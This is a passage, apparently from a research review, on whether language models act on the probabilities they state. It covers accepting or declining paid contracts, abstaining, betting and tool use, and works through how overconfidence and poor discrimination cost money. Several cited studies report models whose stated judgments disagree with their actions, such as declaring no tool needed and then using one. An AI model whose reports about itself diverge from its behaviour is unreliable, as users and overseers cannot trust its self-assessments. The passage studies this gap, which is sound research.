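The contract and penalty results conflict less than they seem to, because a model with a fixed threshold of 75% would pass the first test and fail the second. None of these studies has repeated the contracts with different penalties.

A fixed threshold does not explain why models turned down much more work in one test than in others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was declining about half of its contracts by the fifth offer, with only $1 at risk, while the models in Mohamadi and colleagues' test answered nearly everything with 100 points at risk.

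Model age cannot be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues and Barkan and colleagues both tested the October 2024 versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5. On GPQA with an 8-point penalty for wrong answers, telling Sonnet 3.5 the stakes improved its score only from −2.89 to −2.50. The RiskEval models were mostly newer and did no better. Later models may respond more when the prompt states the threshold, as four leading models did in a study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, but then they don't have to work it out from the penalty.

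Experience of failure explains part of the difference. In the contract experiment, a model saw the result of each contract it accepted, while the other tests asked about each question separately and gave no results. Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts at the end of a run than at the start. The instructions stayed the same and later contracts were no harder on average, so its experience during the run must have caused the drop. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate, however, hardly changed.

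Asking for a probability also affects decisions, but the evidence does not suggest that it makes models decline more. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence estimate from their full prompt, which also contained principles such as truthfulness and humility, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. With the request, the model was also better at withholding answers that would have been wrong. Asking for a probability could therefore help explain why the contract decisions followed the stated probabilities so closely, but it is not enough on its own, because the RiskEval models also stated their confidence, and Wu and colleagues' stepwise prompt asked for an estimate before the decision.

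The way a prompt offers the option to decline can matter far more than the stakes. When Moon gave his small models a threshold of 75% and added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. These models had little room to abstain more, but four others that abstained on only 38–66% of questions also changed their abstention rate by at most 3.4 points.

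The contract prompt similarly required a YES or NO decision, which may have made declining easier than in RiskEval, where declining meant abstaining instead of giving a "best answer". Both experiments also included prompts that advised models to decline when they were not confident, so this advice alone cannot explain the difference. None of the studies tested whether calling the model a contractor affects its decisions.

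The effect of the decision's timing is also untested. A model declined a contract before writing any code, whereas in the question tests it could work out an answer first and then had to withhold it to decline. Training that rewards answers might make a model especially unlikely to withhold one it has finished. Kumaran and colleagues made GPT-4o answer or decline with a single digit, so it could not write out an answer first. But they also urged caution in the prompt and listed declining as one of the numbered options, so their results cannot show whether timing matters.

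A single experiment could test both timing and stakes. Researchers could offer the same programming contracts with penalties of $1 and $10, and ask models to decide before writing the code in half of the runs and after writing it in the other half. If timing explains the conflict, models would decline more often when asked first. If they also have coherent thresholds, they would decline more of the $10 contracts than the $1 contracts at the same stated probability.

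## Whether the stated probability is the one the model acts on

Every comparison so far relies on the assumption that a model decides using the probability it states. In the contract experiment, the model wrote a percentage and then YES or NO on the same line. Each piece of text a language model writes depends on everything before it, so the percentage was part of the model's input when it chose. The model could have picked a percentage almost arbitrarily and then written whichever word usually follows such a number. Its choices would still match its stated probabilities, even if it had no estimate before it wrote one.

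### Asking in one reply or in two

Asking for a probability and a decision in one reply shows whether the model's decision agrees with the number it has just written. This matters to a user who reads the number and expects the decision to fit it. To find out whether the model uses the same estimate for both, researchers have to ask for them in separate conversations that share no text. If the two still agree, the model cannot have copied one from the other.

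Economists have a similar problem when they study people, because stating a belief can change a person's later choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) points out that a model, unlike a person, can make the choice with no trace of having been asked for the belief.

Disagreement between separate contexts is harder to interpret. Suppose a model accepts tasks when it estimates its probability of success at above 50%, and its reasoning about one task leads it to 45% in half of its runs and 55% in the other half. Its choice follows from its estimate in every run, but if researchers take the estimate from one run and the choice from another, the two will conflict half the time.

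A model's stated probability can change with the reasoning that precedes it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without giving a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's probabilities and decisions also generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. Asking for the probability and the decision in separate contexts can therefore make a model look less coherent than it is within a single run.

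This branching method avoids much of the problem with both designs because the stated probability and the choice start from the same assessment, but neither appears in the other's context. It works less well if the shared reasoning already mentions a probability.

Asking for the probability in a separate question can also put the model in a situation unlike the one in which it acts. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of a chess variant with hidden information, testing models on isolated positions overstated their performance in the game by 28 points for one player and 41 for another.

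Asking a model for a number may itself change its later behaviour. One experiment in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models told by a user that their answer was wrong gave up less confident answers more readily, as a consistent model should. The consistency score ran from −1 to 1, with confidence measured by how often the model repeated its answer over 100 attempts. Asking three small models to state their confidence along with the answer raised the score by 0.19 on average, but simply telling them to answer briefly raised it by 0.10. When confidence was calculated from token probabilities instead, asking for a number changed the score by only 0.01.

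### Two tests that assume no utility function

Yamin and colleagues wanted to know whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's actions, without assuming what the model values. They consider agents that choose each action *a* with a probability *q*ₐ, and set these probabilities to maximise

Σ *q*ₐ·EU(*a*) − *C*(*q*).

EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility given the agent's own belief. *C* is a strictly convex function that makes the agent spread its choices over several actions instead of always taking the best one. This covers agents that are risk averse, seek risk, or choose somewhat at random. The main restriction is that utility depends only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case.

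The first test is whether the stated probability includes all the information the agent used to predict the outcome. If it does, then among cases with the same stated probability, knowing the agent's choice should not help predict the outcome. Suppose a model states an 80% chance of success for each of 100 contracts with the same stakes, and researchers run its code on all of them, including those it declined. The code should succeed about as often on the declined contracts as on the accepted ones.

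| Decision | Contracts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Decline | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on these contracts, but it fails the test because it was more likely to complete the ones it accepted than the ones it declined. Risk aversion cannot explain this, since a risk-averse agent has no reason to treat contracts with the same stakes and the same probability differently. Random choice could explain why the model accepted only some of the contracts, but not why it was more likely to complete those. The model must have used information that its stated probability left out. If it had succeeded on half of the accepted contracts and half of the declined ones, it would have passed despite being overconfident by 30 points.

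The second test is whether the model's acceptance rate moves in only one direction as the stated probability rises. Suppose researchers sort contracts into four groups, from the lowest stated probabilities to the highest. A model that accepts 10%, 30%, 55% and 85% of the contracts in each group, in that order, passes. A model that accepts 10%, 60%, 40% and 85% fails, because no utility function makes accepting more attractive as the probability rises from the first group to the second, but less attractive as it rises from the second to the third.

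When there are more than two actions, Yamin and colleagues give each action a value between 0 and 1 for how much it gains when the event becomes certain. They check whether the average value of the chosen actions rises from group to group. Since they do not know the model's utilities, they search for the values that make the smallest rise as large as possible, and report that rise as the margin. A negative margin means no utility function fits. The first model above has a margin of 0.20 and the second has a margin of −0.20.

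Yamin and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about utility, such data can test only these two conditions. If a model passes both tests, some near-rational agent that really held the stated beliefs would behave the same way. Neither test is enough alone. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to accept a contract passes the first test, because its choices are unrelated to the outcome.

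A model can pass both tests without acting on the exact probability it states. Discounting every estimate by the same amount leaves the cases in the same order, so it changes neither test's result. The tests therefore cannot rule out discounting as the reason for the high thresholds in the contract experiment.

Rounding can also cause a failure, even if the model isn't misrepresenting its estimate. A model that rounds 78% and 82% to 80% may accept only the contracts it rated at 82%, and its choices will then contain information that the rounded number lacks. Random variation between separate contexts has the same effect.

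### Stated probabilities in medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two used real patient records, and the other two used statistical models built by a paediatric expert. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, five times each. In one context, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred.

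The researchers measured how much information the stated probability left out by predicting the patient's true condition first from that probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared prediction error, along with the margin from the second test, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the choice | Average margin |
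|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

A statistical test found some information missing from the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task, even after the probabilities were recalibrated. But the missing information was often of little practical use. Knowing the model's choice improved predictions most on heart disease, by an average of 16%, compared with 2% on fever. It did not improve them for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, and the averages for that model and for DeepSeek-R1 are uncertain enough to be consistent with no improvement.

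The models did better on the second test. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and clearly negative in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, where it was −0.011. In the other six, the margin was not clearly different from zero.

The researchers also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of their chances with and without a given symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do better on this one. A model's choices can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities contradict each other.

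### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that no single answer reveals a model's belief exactly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They asked 16 questions about each case, in separate contexts.

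Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, and as a choice between ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions with explicit stakes, in three forms that are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected payoff. For example, a model should act above a probability of 20% in each of these cases:

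- The prompt tells it to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- A bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not.
- Missing the disease costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model with one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case. The stated probability equals *z* on average, with some noise. The chance of saying yes to a decision *j* rises with *z* according to

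log[P(yes)/P(no)] = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*·log[*z*/(1 − *z*)],

where β*ⱼ* is positive. The value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely is the threshold for that decision. After fitting the model on some cases, they took new ones, inferred *z* from one set of answers and predicted the rest. If a language model's answers had no common source, one number per case could not predict them.

For the most capable models, stated probabilities predicted decisions well. The researchers inferred a hidden number for each case, *z*, from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. The predictions ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time, where 50% is chance, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions, which counts against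 the idea that models use one estimate when they report and another when they decide.

For the best models, a single stated probability captured more than 90% of the predictive power of the other 15 answers combined. The share was much lower for weak models. Predictive power here means how far above chance (50%) a predictor is at putting pairs in the right order. For example, if the 15 answers together order 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 86%, they are 40 and 36 points above chance, so the share is 36/40, or 90%.

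The strongest models also came close to using the thresholds in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's. The weaker models' thresholds also depended on the wording. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Their answers to the different wordings still rose and fell together, so they seem to have some sense of which cases are more likely but no fixed scale for expressing it.

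These results look better than those of RiskEval, where raising the penalty hardly changed how often models abstained, but the two studies cover different ranges of thresholds. All of Smolin and Wilder's instructed thresholds were between 5% and 33%, because the possible gain was always larger than the possible loss. RiskEval's models did worst at penalties that put the threshold above 90%. Smolin and Wilder also told the models to reason before every answer, so a model could estimate a probability, compare it with the threshold and then choose, which the contract prompt did not allow.

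### Where statements and actions disagree

Pal and colleagues found much less agreement between models' stated probabilities and their bets. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. In one context, a model gave its probability. In another, it was given the market's probability and bet part of $100 on Yes or No. A model that states 60% when the market's probability is 45% should bet on Yes, whatever the size of its bet.

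The models bet on the side their stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. When told to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models placed bets that were further from the best bet for their stated beliefs than betting nothing would have been.

Most of the models could work out such bets. Every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side when offered a market that put a fair coin's chance of heads at 25% or 75%. On the real questions, the models might have treated the market price as evidence, but this alone should not reverse a bet. A model that lowers its estimate from 60% to 50% after seeing a price of 45% should still bet on Yes.

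Random variation is not a good explanation either, because the models mostly chose the same sides whether the prompt told them to maximise money or its logarithm, with a correlation of about 90%. The betting prompt therefore seems to have consistently led them to a different estimate, or to a choice that did not depend on their estimate. It told them to form their own estimate before betting, but Pal and colleagues did not record whether that estimate matched the one from the other context. Smolin and Wilder did not show a market price in their bets, and their best models were more than a year newer. Either difference could explain why the bets in their study agreed better with the stated beliefs.

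Better-calibrated models were not much more consistent. Across all of Pal and colleagues' experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

Tool use gives another way to compare a model's stated judgments with its behavior. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, some of which needed outside tools, for example to get live data. In one context, the model listed the tools it would need without starting the task. In the other, it did the task and could use any tool. The table covers the 398 tasks, such as translation, that the researchers judged a model could do without tools.

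| Model | Said it needed no tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% |

On at least 35% of these tasks, GPT-5 answered that it needed no tool and then used one. GPT-4.1 often answered that it needed a tool and then didn't use one. Qwen3-Max's answers matched its actions more often overall, but it was usually wrong, because it both requested and used tools on most tasks that did not require them.

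These figures do not show that the models chose badly. If using a tool has no downside and raises the chance of success from 95% to 97%, doing so maximises expected utility even though the model could probably manage without it. Li and colleagues asked which tools were necessary but did not ask for a probability, so their results cannot show whether tool use followed a threshold.

Pal and colleagues came closer to testing this with 400 trivia questions. They asked the model in one context how confident it was in its answer, and in a separate one offered it a reliable search tool to use only if unsure. Models generally searched less often when they were more confident, but the relationship was moderate, and for Mistral Small's stated confidence it was close to zero.

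### Why choices alone cannot reveal the belief

Researchers might try to avoid the problem by inferring a model's beliefs from its choices rather than from its statements. Helzner shows why this is difficult. He assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal α times the difference in their expected utilities, where α is the agent's sensitivity to that difference. An agent with an α of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high α nearly always chooses the option with higher expected utility.

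Applied to a contract, let failure have a utility of 0, success a utility of 1, and declining a utility of *v*. The expected utility of accepting is then just the probability of success *p*, so

log[P(accept)/P(decline)] = α(*p* − *v*).

An agent with an α of 20 that believes it has a 45% chance of success and values declining at 0.50 accepts about 27% of the time, because the difference is −0.05 and the log-odds of accepting are therefore −1. A more confident and more cautious agent with the same α, a *p* of 60% and a *v* of 0.65 accepts equally often. If the second agent's probabilities are 15 points higher on every contract, the two agents can't be distinguished by their choices.

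Sensitivity is easier to recover because it determines how reliably an agent picks the better option. From choices alone, one can infer only the product of α and the utility differences. Fixing the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 limits how large those differences can be, and Helzner's assumptions about plausible values supply the remaining information needed to estimate α separately. He tested this on 50 simulated agents with known parameters. His 90% intervals for α contained the true value for 45 of them and were usually narrow enough to be useful, though less so for highly sensitive agents. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and errors in the two tended to occur together.

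Choices between lotteries with known odds should help identify an agent's utilities, because they depend on those utilities but not on the agent's beliefs about uncertain events. Helzner proved that, with unlimited data, a varied enough set of lotteries identifies the utilities exactly. But in his simulations, replacing some ordinary choices with lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. Lotteries between which the agent is nearly indifferent might narrow them more.

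Researchers derived utility functions from the contract decisions by using the model's stated probability as *p*. These functions are reliable only to the extent that the model acts on that probability, since a risk-neutral model that discounts its own estimates would look risk averse.

Telling a model what to value still leaves some uncertainty about its utilities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study led by Yamin that inferred models' preferences from their beliefs and decisions together. Models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user had specified.

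### From outside events to the model's own success

Most of these experiments concern events outside the model, such as whether a patient is ill or a player is a werewolf. A model's beliefs about its own success may work differently. Its training text contains a great deal about kidney disease but much less about which programs that model can write, so it could have a stable estimate of a patient's risk but not of its own chance of writing a working program. Smolin and Wilder's results do not show that a model's forecast of its own success would predict its decisions equally well.

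The closest evidence concerns models' confidence in answers they have already given. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence in a separate step, before offering them the option to abstain. In all four, the ratings helped predict later abstentions even after accounting for the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible answers. Because the ratings came from a separate step, the models could not have matched their decisions to a number they had just written.

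Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activity on 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, then added the difference to its activity on new questions. The model abstained less often when pushed towards high confidence and more often when pushed towards low confidence. However, they had chosen the 50 questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its probability of abstaining, so the added difference may represent a tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

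Kumaran's later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that the stated number may partly express such a tendency. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing that they would later choose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for confidence calculated from token probabilities.

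A simple cut-off could produce this result. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. Part of the stated number seems to reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer, regardless of the evidence for it. If so, the number and the choice can agree because both reflect that readiness, without the model estimating a probability and acting on it.

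None of these studies asked a model to predict its chance of success in one context and to decide whether to accept the task in another. The methods would transfer easily to programming contracts. A model could reason about a problem without solving it, then state its chance of success in one branch and accept or decline in another. Researchers would then have it attempt every problem, including those it declined, and run its code. Each problem would need several attempts because success can vary between them. If accepted contracts succeeded more often than declined ones with the same stated probability and stakes, the decisions would contain information about the model's ability that its stated probabilities missed, and a rule based only on those probabilities would ignore it.

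## How overconfidence turns consistent choices into losses

A model whose choices follow from its stated probabilities can still lose money if those probabilities are too high. Suppose its stated chance of success at a task is 70% but its true chance is 40%, and it gains $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. Accepting is the coherent choice, because by the model's estimate it is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or $0.40 on average. The true expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6, or −$0.20. Declining pays nothing, so the model's expected regret from accepting is $0.20.

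### Which errors cost money

Let *p* be the true chance of success, *b* the reward, *c* the penalty and *t* the break-even probability, *c*/(*b* + *c*). The true expected payoff of an attempt is then

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* = (*b* + *c*)(*p* − *t*).

If the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of *t*, a model that acts on the stated probability makes the same choice as it would using the true one, and its regret is zero. If they are on opposite sides, it makes the wrong choice, and its regret is (*b* + *c*) times the distance between *p* and *t*. In the example above, that is 2 × 0.1, or $0.20.

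The stated probability determines whether there is a loss, but not its size. The table shows this for stakes of $1 each way, where the break-even probability is 50%.

| True chance | Stated chance | Decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | accept | $0 |
| 40% | 45% | decline | $0 |
| 40% | 55% | accept | $0.20 |
| 40% | 95% | accept | $0.20 |
| 10% | 55% | accept | $0.80 |

The 35-point error in the first row causes no loss, while the 15-point error in the third causes as large a loss as the 55-point error in the fourth. The largest losses come from mistakes on tasks that the model has almost no chance of completing.

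If a model overestimates its chance of success, the only mistake this can cause is accepting a task it should have declined, where it can lose at most the penalty *c*. Underestimating can only make it decline a task it should have accepted, which forgoes at most the reward *b*. Overconfidence is therefore the more dangerous error when *c* is much larger than *b*.

### Losses over many tasks

Suppose a model receives many offers whose true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It overestimates every chance by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1, and accepts whenever its estimate is above break-even.

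When success earns $1 and failure loses $1, a model with accurate estimates accepts only offers with a true chance of success above 0.5. These are half of the offers, and their average chance is 0.75, so they pay $0.50 on average and the model earns $0.25 per offer received. The overconfident model accepts every offer with a true chance above 0.2. These are 80% of the offers, and their average chance is 0.6, so they pay $0.20 on average and the model earns $0.16 per offer received.

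With a penalty of $9, the break-even chance of success rises to 0.9. The accurate model accepts only the top tenth of offers, which are worth $0.50 each on average, so it earns $0.05 per offer received. The overconfident model accepts every offer with a true chance above 0.6. It succeeds on 80% of these, so it loses an average of $1 on each one it accepts and $0.40 per offer received, which is worse than declining everything. Its own estimates imply a gain of $0.35 per offer received.

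The overconfident model wrongly accepts 30% of offers at both penalties, and the true chances of success on those offers are on average 0.15 below break-even. The regret formula multiplies that gap by 2 at the lower penalty and by 10 at the higher one, so the bias costs $0.09 per offer at the lower penalty and $0.45 at the higher.

In general, a bias of *e* in this population causes a share *e* of wrong acceptances, on average *e*/2 below break-even, as long as *e* is no larger than *t*. The loss per offer is

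(*b* + *c*)*e*²/2.

Halving the bias therefore removes three quarters of the loss. Under the formula, a bias of 0.5 wipes out all profit when the penalty is $1, but a bias of only 0.1 does so when the penalty is $9. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident of the three models tested on terminal tasks, overestimated its success rate by more than 0.1.

The next table adds a model that underestimates every chance by 0.3, down to a minimum of 0, and a third pair of stakes.

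| Reward and penalty | Accurate estimates | 0.3 too high | 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | $0.25 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| $1 and $9 | $0.05 | −$0.40 | $0 |
| $9 and $1 | $4.05 | $4.00 | $3.60 |

When a model gains $9 for success and loses $1 for failure, almost every task is worth attempting, so underconfidence costs it more than overconfidence, which does little harm.

### What calibrated estimates can earn

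When a calibrated model gives a task a probability *q*, accepting it pays (*b* + *c*)(*q* − *t*) on average, which is positive exactly when *q* is above the break-even probability *t*. A model that follows its estimates therefore accepts all the groups of tasks that make money and no others, so no other rule based only on those estimates has a higher expected profit.

A model can be calibrated and still misjudge individual tasks. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance of success on every task in a group, but its true chance is 100% on half of them and 20% on the other half. It is calibrated, since 60% of the tasks succeed. If it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, it should accept them all, earning an average of $0.20 per task. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would accept only the certain ones and earn $0.50 per task in the group.

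The overconfident model in the previous example also loses information of this kind. It states 100% for every task with a true chance of 0.7 or more, and these tasks succeed 85% of the time on average. Replacing each stated probability with the actual success rate would turn 100% into 85% and lower every other estimate by 30 points. At a penalty of $1, this correction restores the full profit of $0.25 per offer. At a penalty of $9, every corrected estimate is below the break-even probability of 90%, so the model declines everything. It avoids losing $0.40 per offer but cannot earn the $0.05 that an accurate model would. Its estimates don't distinguish tasks above 90% from those between 70% and 90%, so it cannot accept only the profitable ones.

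A model's discrimination therefore limits its profit even when its calibration is perfect. If each task is one that the model either can or cannot do, its expected profit per offer is

*f*·TPR·*b* − (1 − *f*)·FPR·*c*.

Here *f* is the share of offered tasks that the model can do. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those tasks that it accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the other tasks that it accepts. The model earns the highest possible profit, *f*·*b*, only if it accepts every task it can do and no others.

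Each acceptance threshold gives one point on the ROC curve, which plots the share of doable tasks the model accepts (TPR) against the share of undoable tasks it accepts (FPR). A bias that preserves the order of the model's estimates only changes which point a given threshold selects. If the model can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, earns *b* for each success and loses *c* for each failure, it makes a profit only if TPR/FPR is above (1 − *f*)*c*/(*fb*). For example, when it can do half of the tasks and the penalty is nine times the reward, it must accept doable tasks at more than nine times the rate of undoable ones to make a profit. If no point on its curve meets this condition, the best policy is to decline everything.

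### GPT-4.1 with the best possible threshold

In their forum post, Barkan and colleagues used this formula to separate the earnings lost to overconfidence from those lost to poor discrimination. They used each model's estimates and results on the BigCodeBench problems to calculate what it would have earned under a fixed acceptance rule, with the reward and penalty both set to 1. To compare models of different ability, they weighted the problems so that each model could solve half of the contracts drawn.

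The table shows GPT-4.1's results under two ways of setting the threshold. The direct method uses the break-even probability, and the recalibrated method uses the threshold that would have earned the most given the model's actual results.

| Rule | Threshold | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | 0 |
| Recalibrated | 97% | about 0.1 |
| Perfect foresight | none needed | 0.5 |

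The direct rule earned nothing because it accepted every contract and GPT-4.1 failed half of them. The best threshold was 97%, so it declined contracts that the model rated as 95% likely to succeed. Its profit of 0.1 implies that it accepted solvable contracts only about 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones.

Of the 0.5 that GPT-4.1 missed by following its own estimates, overconfidence therefore accounts for about 0.1 and limited discrimination for the other 0.4. The 0.4 is probably too large, because the researchers ran each problem once and counted it as solvable if that attempt passed. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so even a model that knew its exact chance on every problem could not predict those results and would earn less than 0.5.

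Llama 3 70B was the least capable model tested but had the highest expected profit. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to its being less overconfident. The other models' greater capability gave them no direct advantage, because the weighting made every model equally likely to succeed on a random contract.

Even with the best threshold, the models did clearly better than chance only when the share of solvable contracts was in a narrow middle range. To see why, suppose a threshold accepts 50% of the contracts a model can do and 30% of those it can't.

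| Share of contracts the model can do | Profit with this threshold | Profit from declining all | Profit from accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.14 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0 | 0.60 |

When most contracts are too hard, the losses from the many failures outweigh the gains from the few successes, so declining everything is better. When most are easy, declining half of the solvable ones loses more than avoiding the failures saves. Other thresholds might do better at either extreme, but the best one tends towards declining or accepting nearly everything, and neither policy requires an estimate of the chance of success.

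The recalibrated threshold depends on results that a model would not usually have before taking the work, so Barkan and colleagues suggest that a user with records of the model's past performance could set it instead. They also ignored risk aversion, reasoning that a rational agent cares only about expected profit when the stakes are small compared with its wealth.

### Disappointment without average bias

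A model can overestimate the value of the tasks it accepts even if its errors average zero across all the tasks it considers. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision makers who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its value was overestimated. Picking the highest estimate favours both good options and overestimated ones, so the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average.

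Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who chooses that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. With 30 such options, the expected shortfall is about 2.

The effect is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best one is more likely to have the highest estimate. If the three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper. A simulation error in the original had made the effect look smaller, with an overestimate of 0.22 instead of 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart.

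The same thing happens when a model accepts every task above a threshold. Suppose its true chance of success is 40% on each of 300 tasks, but its estimates are 20% for 100 tasks, 40% for another 100 and 60% for the rest. Its average estimate is 40%, so its measured overconfidence is zero. If it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, it accepts only the tasks it rated at 60%. Its estimates imply an average gain of $0.20 per accepted task, but it loses an average of $0.20.

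This is consistent with the result that calibrated estimates are the best guide, because the model in the example is not calibrated. The tasks it rates at 60% succeed 40% of the time. Its estimates are unbiased only in that their errors average to zero across tasks with the same true chance of success. Calibration is the stricter condition, and it matters here because the model's decisions depend on its estimates, not on the true chances.

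A model's average overconfidence across all tasks can therefore understate how much it overestimates its chance of success on the tasks it accepts. Conversely, results from accepted tasks alone make a model look more overconfident than it is in general, as probably happened with the mathematics problems that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the effect with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The idea is to move each estimate towards the average for tasks of that kind, and to move it further if the estimates are noisy. If *q* is the estimate and *m* is the average true chance, the best straight-line correction for unbiased estimates is

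*m* + *w*(*q* − *m*),

where *w* is the variance of the true chances divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. For example, if true chances average 50% and both standard deviations are 15 points, *w* is one half and an estimate of 90% becomes 70%. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4, where break-even is 80%, the model should then decline a task that it would have accepted at face value.

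The correction requires knowing how much the true chances vary. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate this variation from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both used this method.

### When caution makes up for overconfidence

An overconfident model can earn more by being more cautious than its own estimates justify. Suppose stakes are $1 and every estimate is 30 percentage points too high for the population of tasks above. If the model takes its estimates at face value and accepts tasks it rates above 50%, it earns $0.16 per offer. If it raises the threshold to 80%, it accepts exactly the tasks with a true chance above 50% and earns the maximum of $0.25 per offer. A threshold of 75% earns almost as much, about $0.248.

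The cautious model declines tasks that it gives a 75% chance of success, although by that estimate each would earn $0.50 on average. Training it to accept every task with a positive expected payoff by its own estimates would make its choices fit its stated probabilities better but reduce its earnings.

A threshold of 80% could still be coherent if the model is risk averse. But an overconfident model can also lose less by making choices that no utility function could justify. In the same population with a penalty of $9, the model that follows its estimates loses $0.40 per offer. If it tossed a coin each time it was about to accept, and declined on tails, its choices would be less coherent. But it would lose only $0.20 per offer, because the tasks it accepts lose money on average and it would accept fewer of them.

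At the lower penalty, the tasks that the overconfident model accepts are profitable as a group, so declining half of them at random would cut its profit from $0.16 to $0.08. Declining more tasks would raise profit only if the model mainly declined those it is less likely to complete.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 seems to have benefited from this kind of caution in the contract experiment. Its stated probabilities stayed too high and its AUROC did not improve, but its profit rose as it accepted fewer contracts. Declining at random would have earned nothing, so the model must have declined more of the contracts it could not do. GPT-4.1 did not become more selective, and its profit stayed near zero.

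Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern in the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, whose profits rose substantially with only slight gains in AUROC. They attribute this to risk aversion, which made the models accept far fewer contracts after a modest fall in confidence. If Sonnet 3.5 had accepted every contract that it rated above 50%, it would probably have declined fewer of the contracts that it went on to fail.

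Making a model follow its stated probabilities can also help. It did in RiskEval, where the models had been answering questions even when their confidence, though inflated, was too low to justify answering.

### People who enter markets

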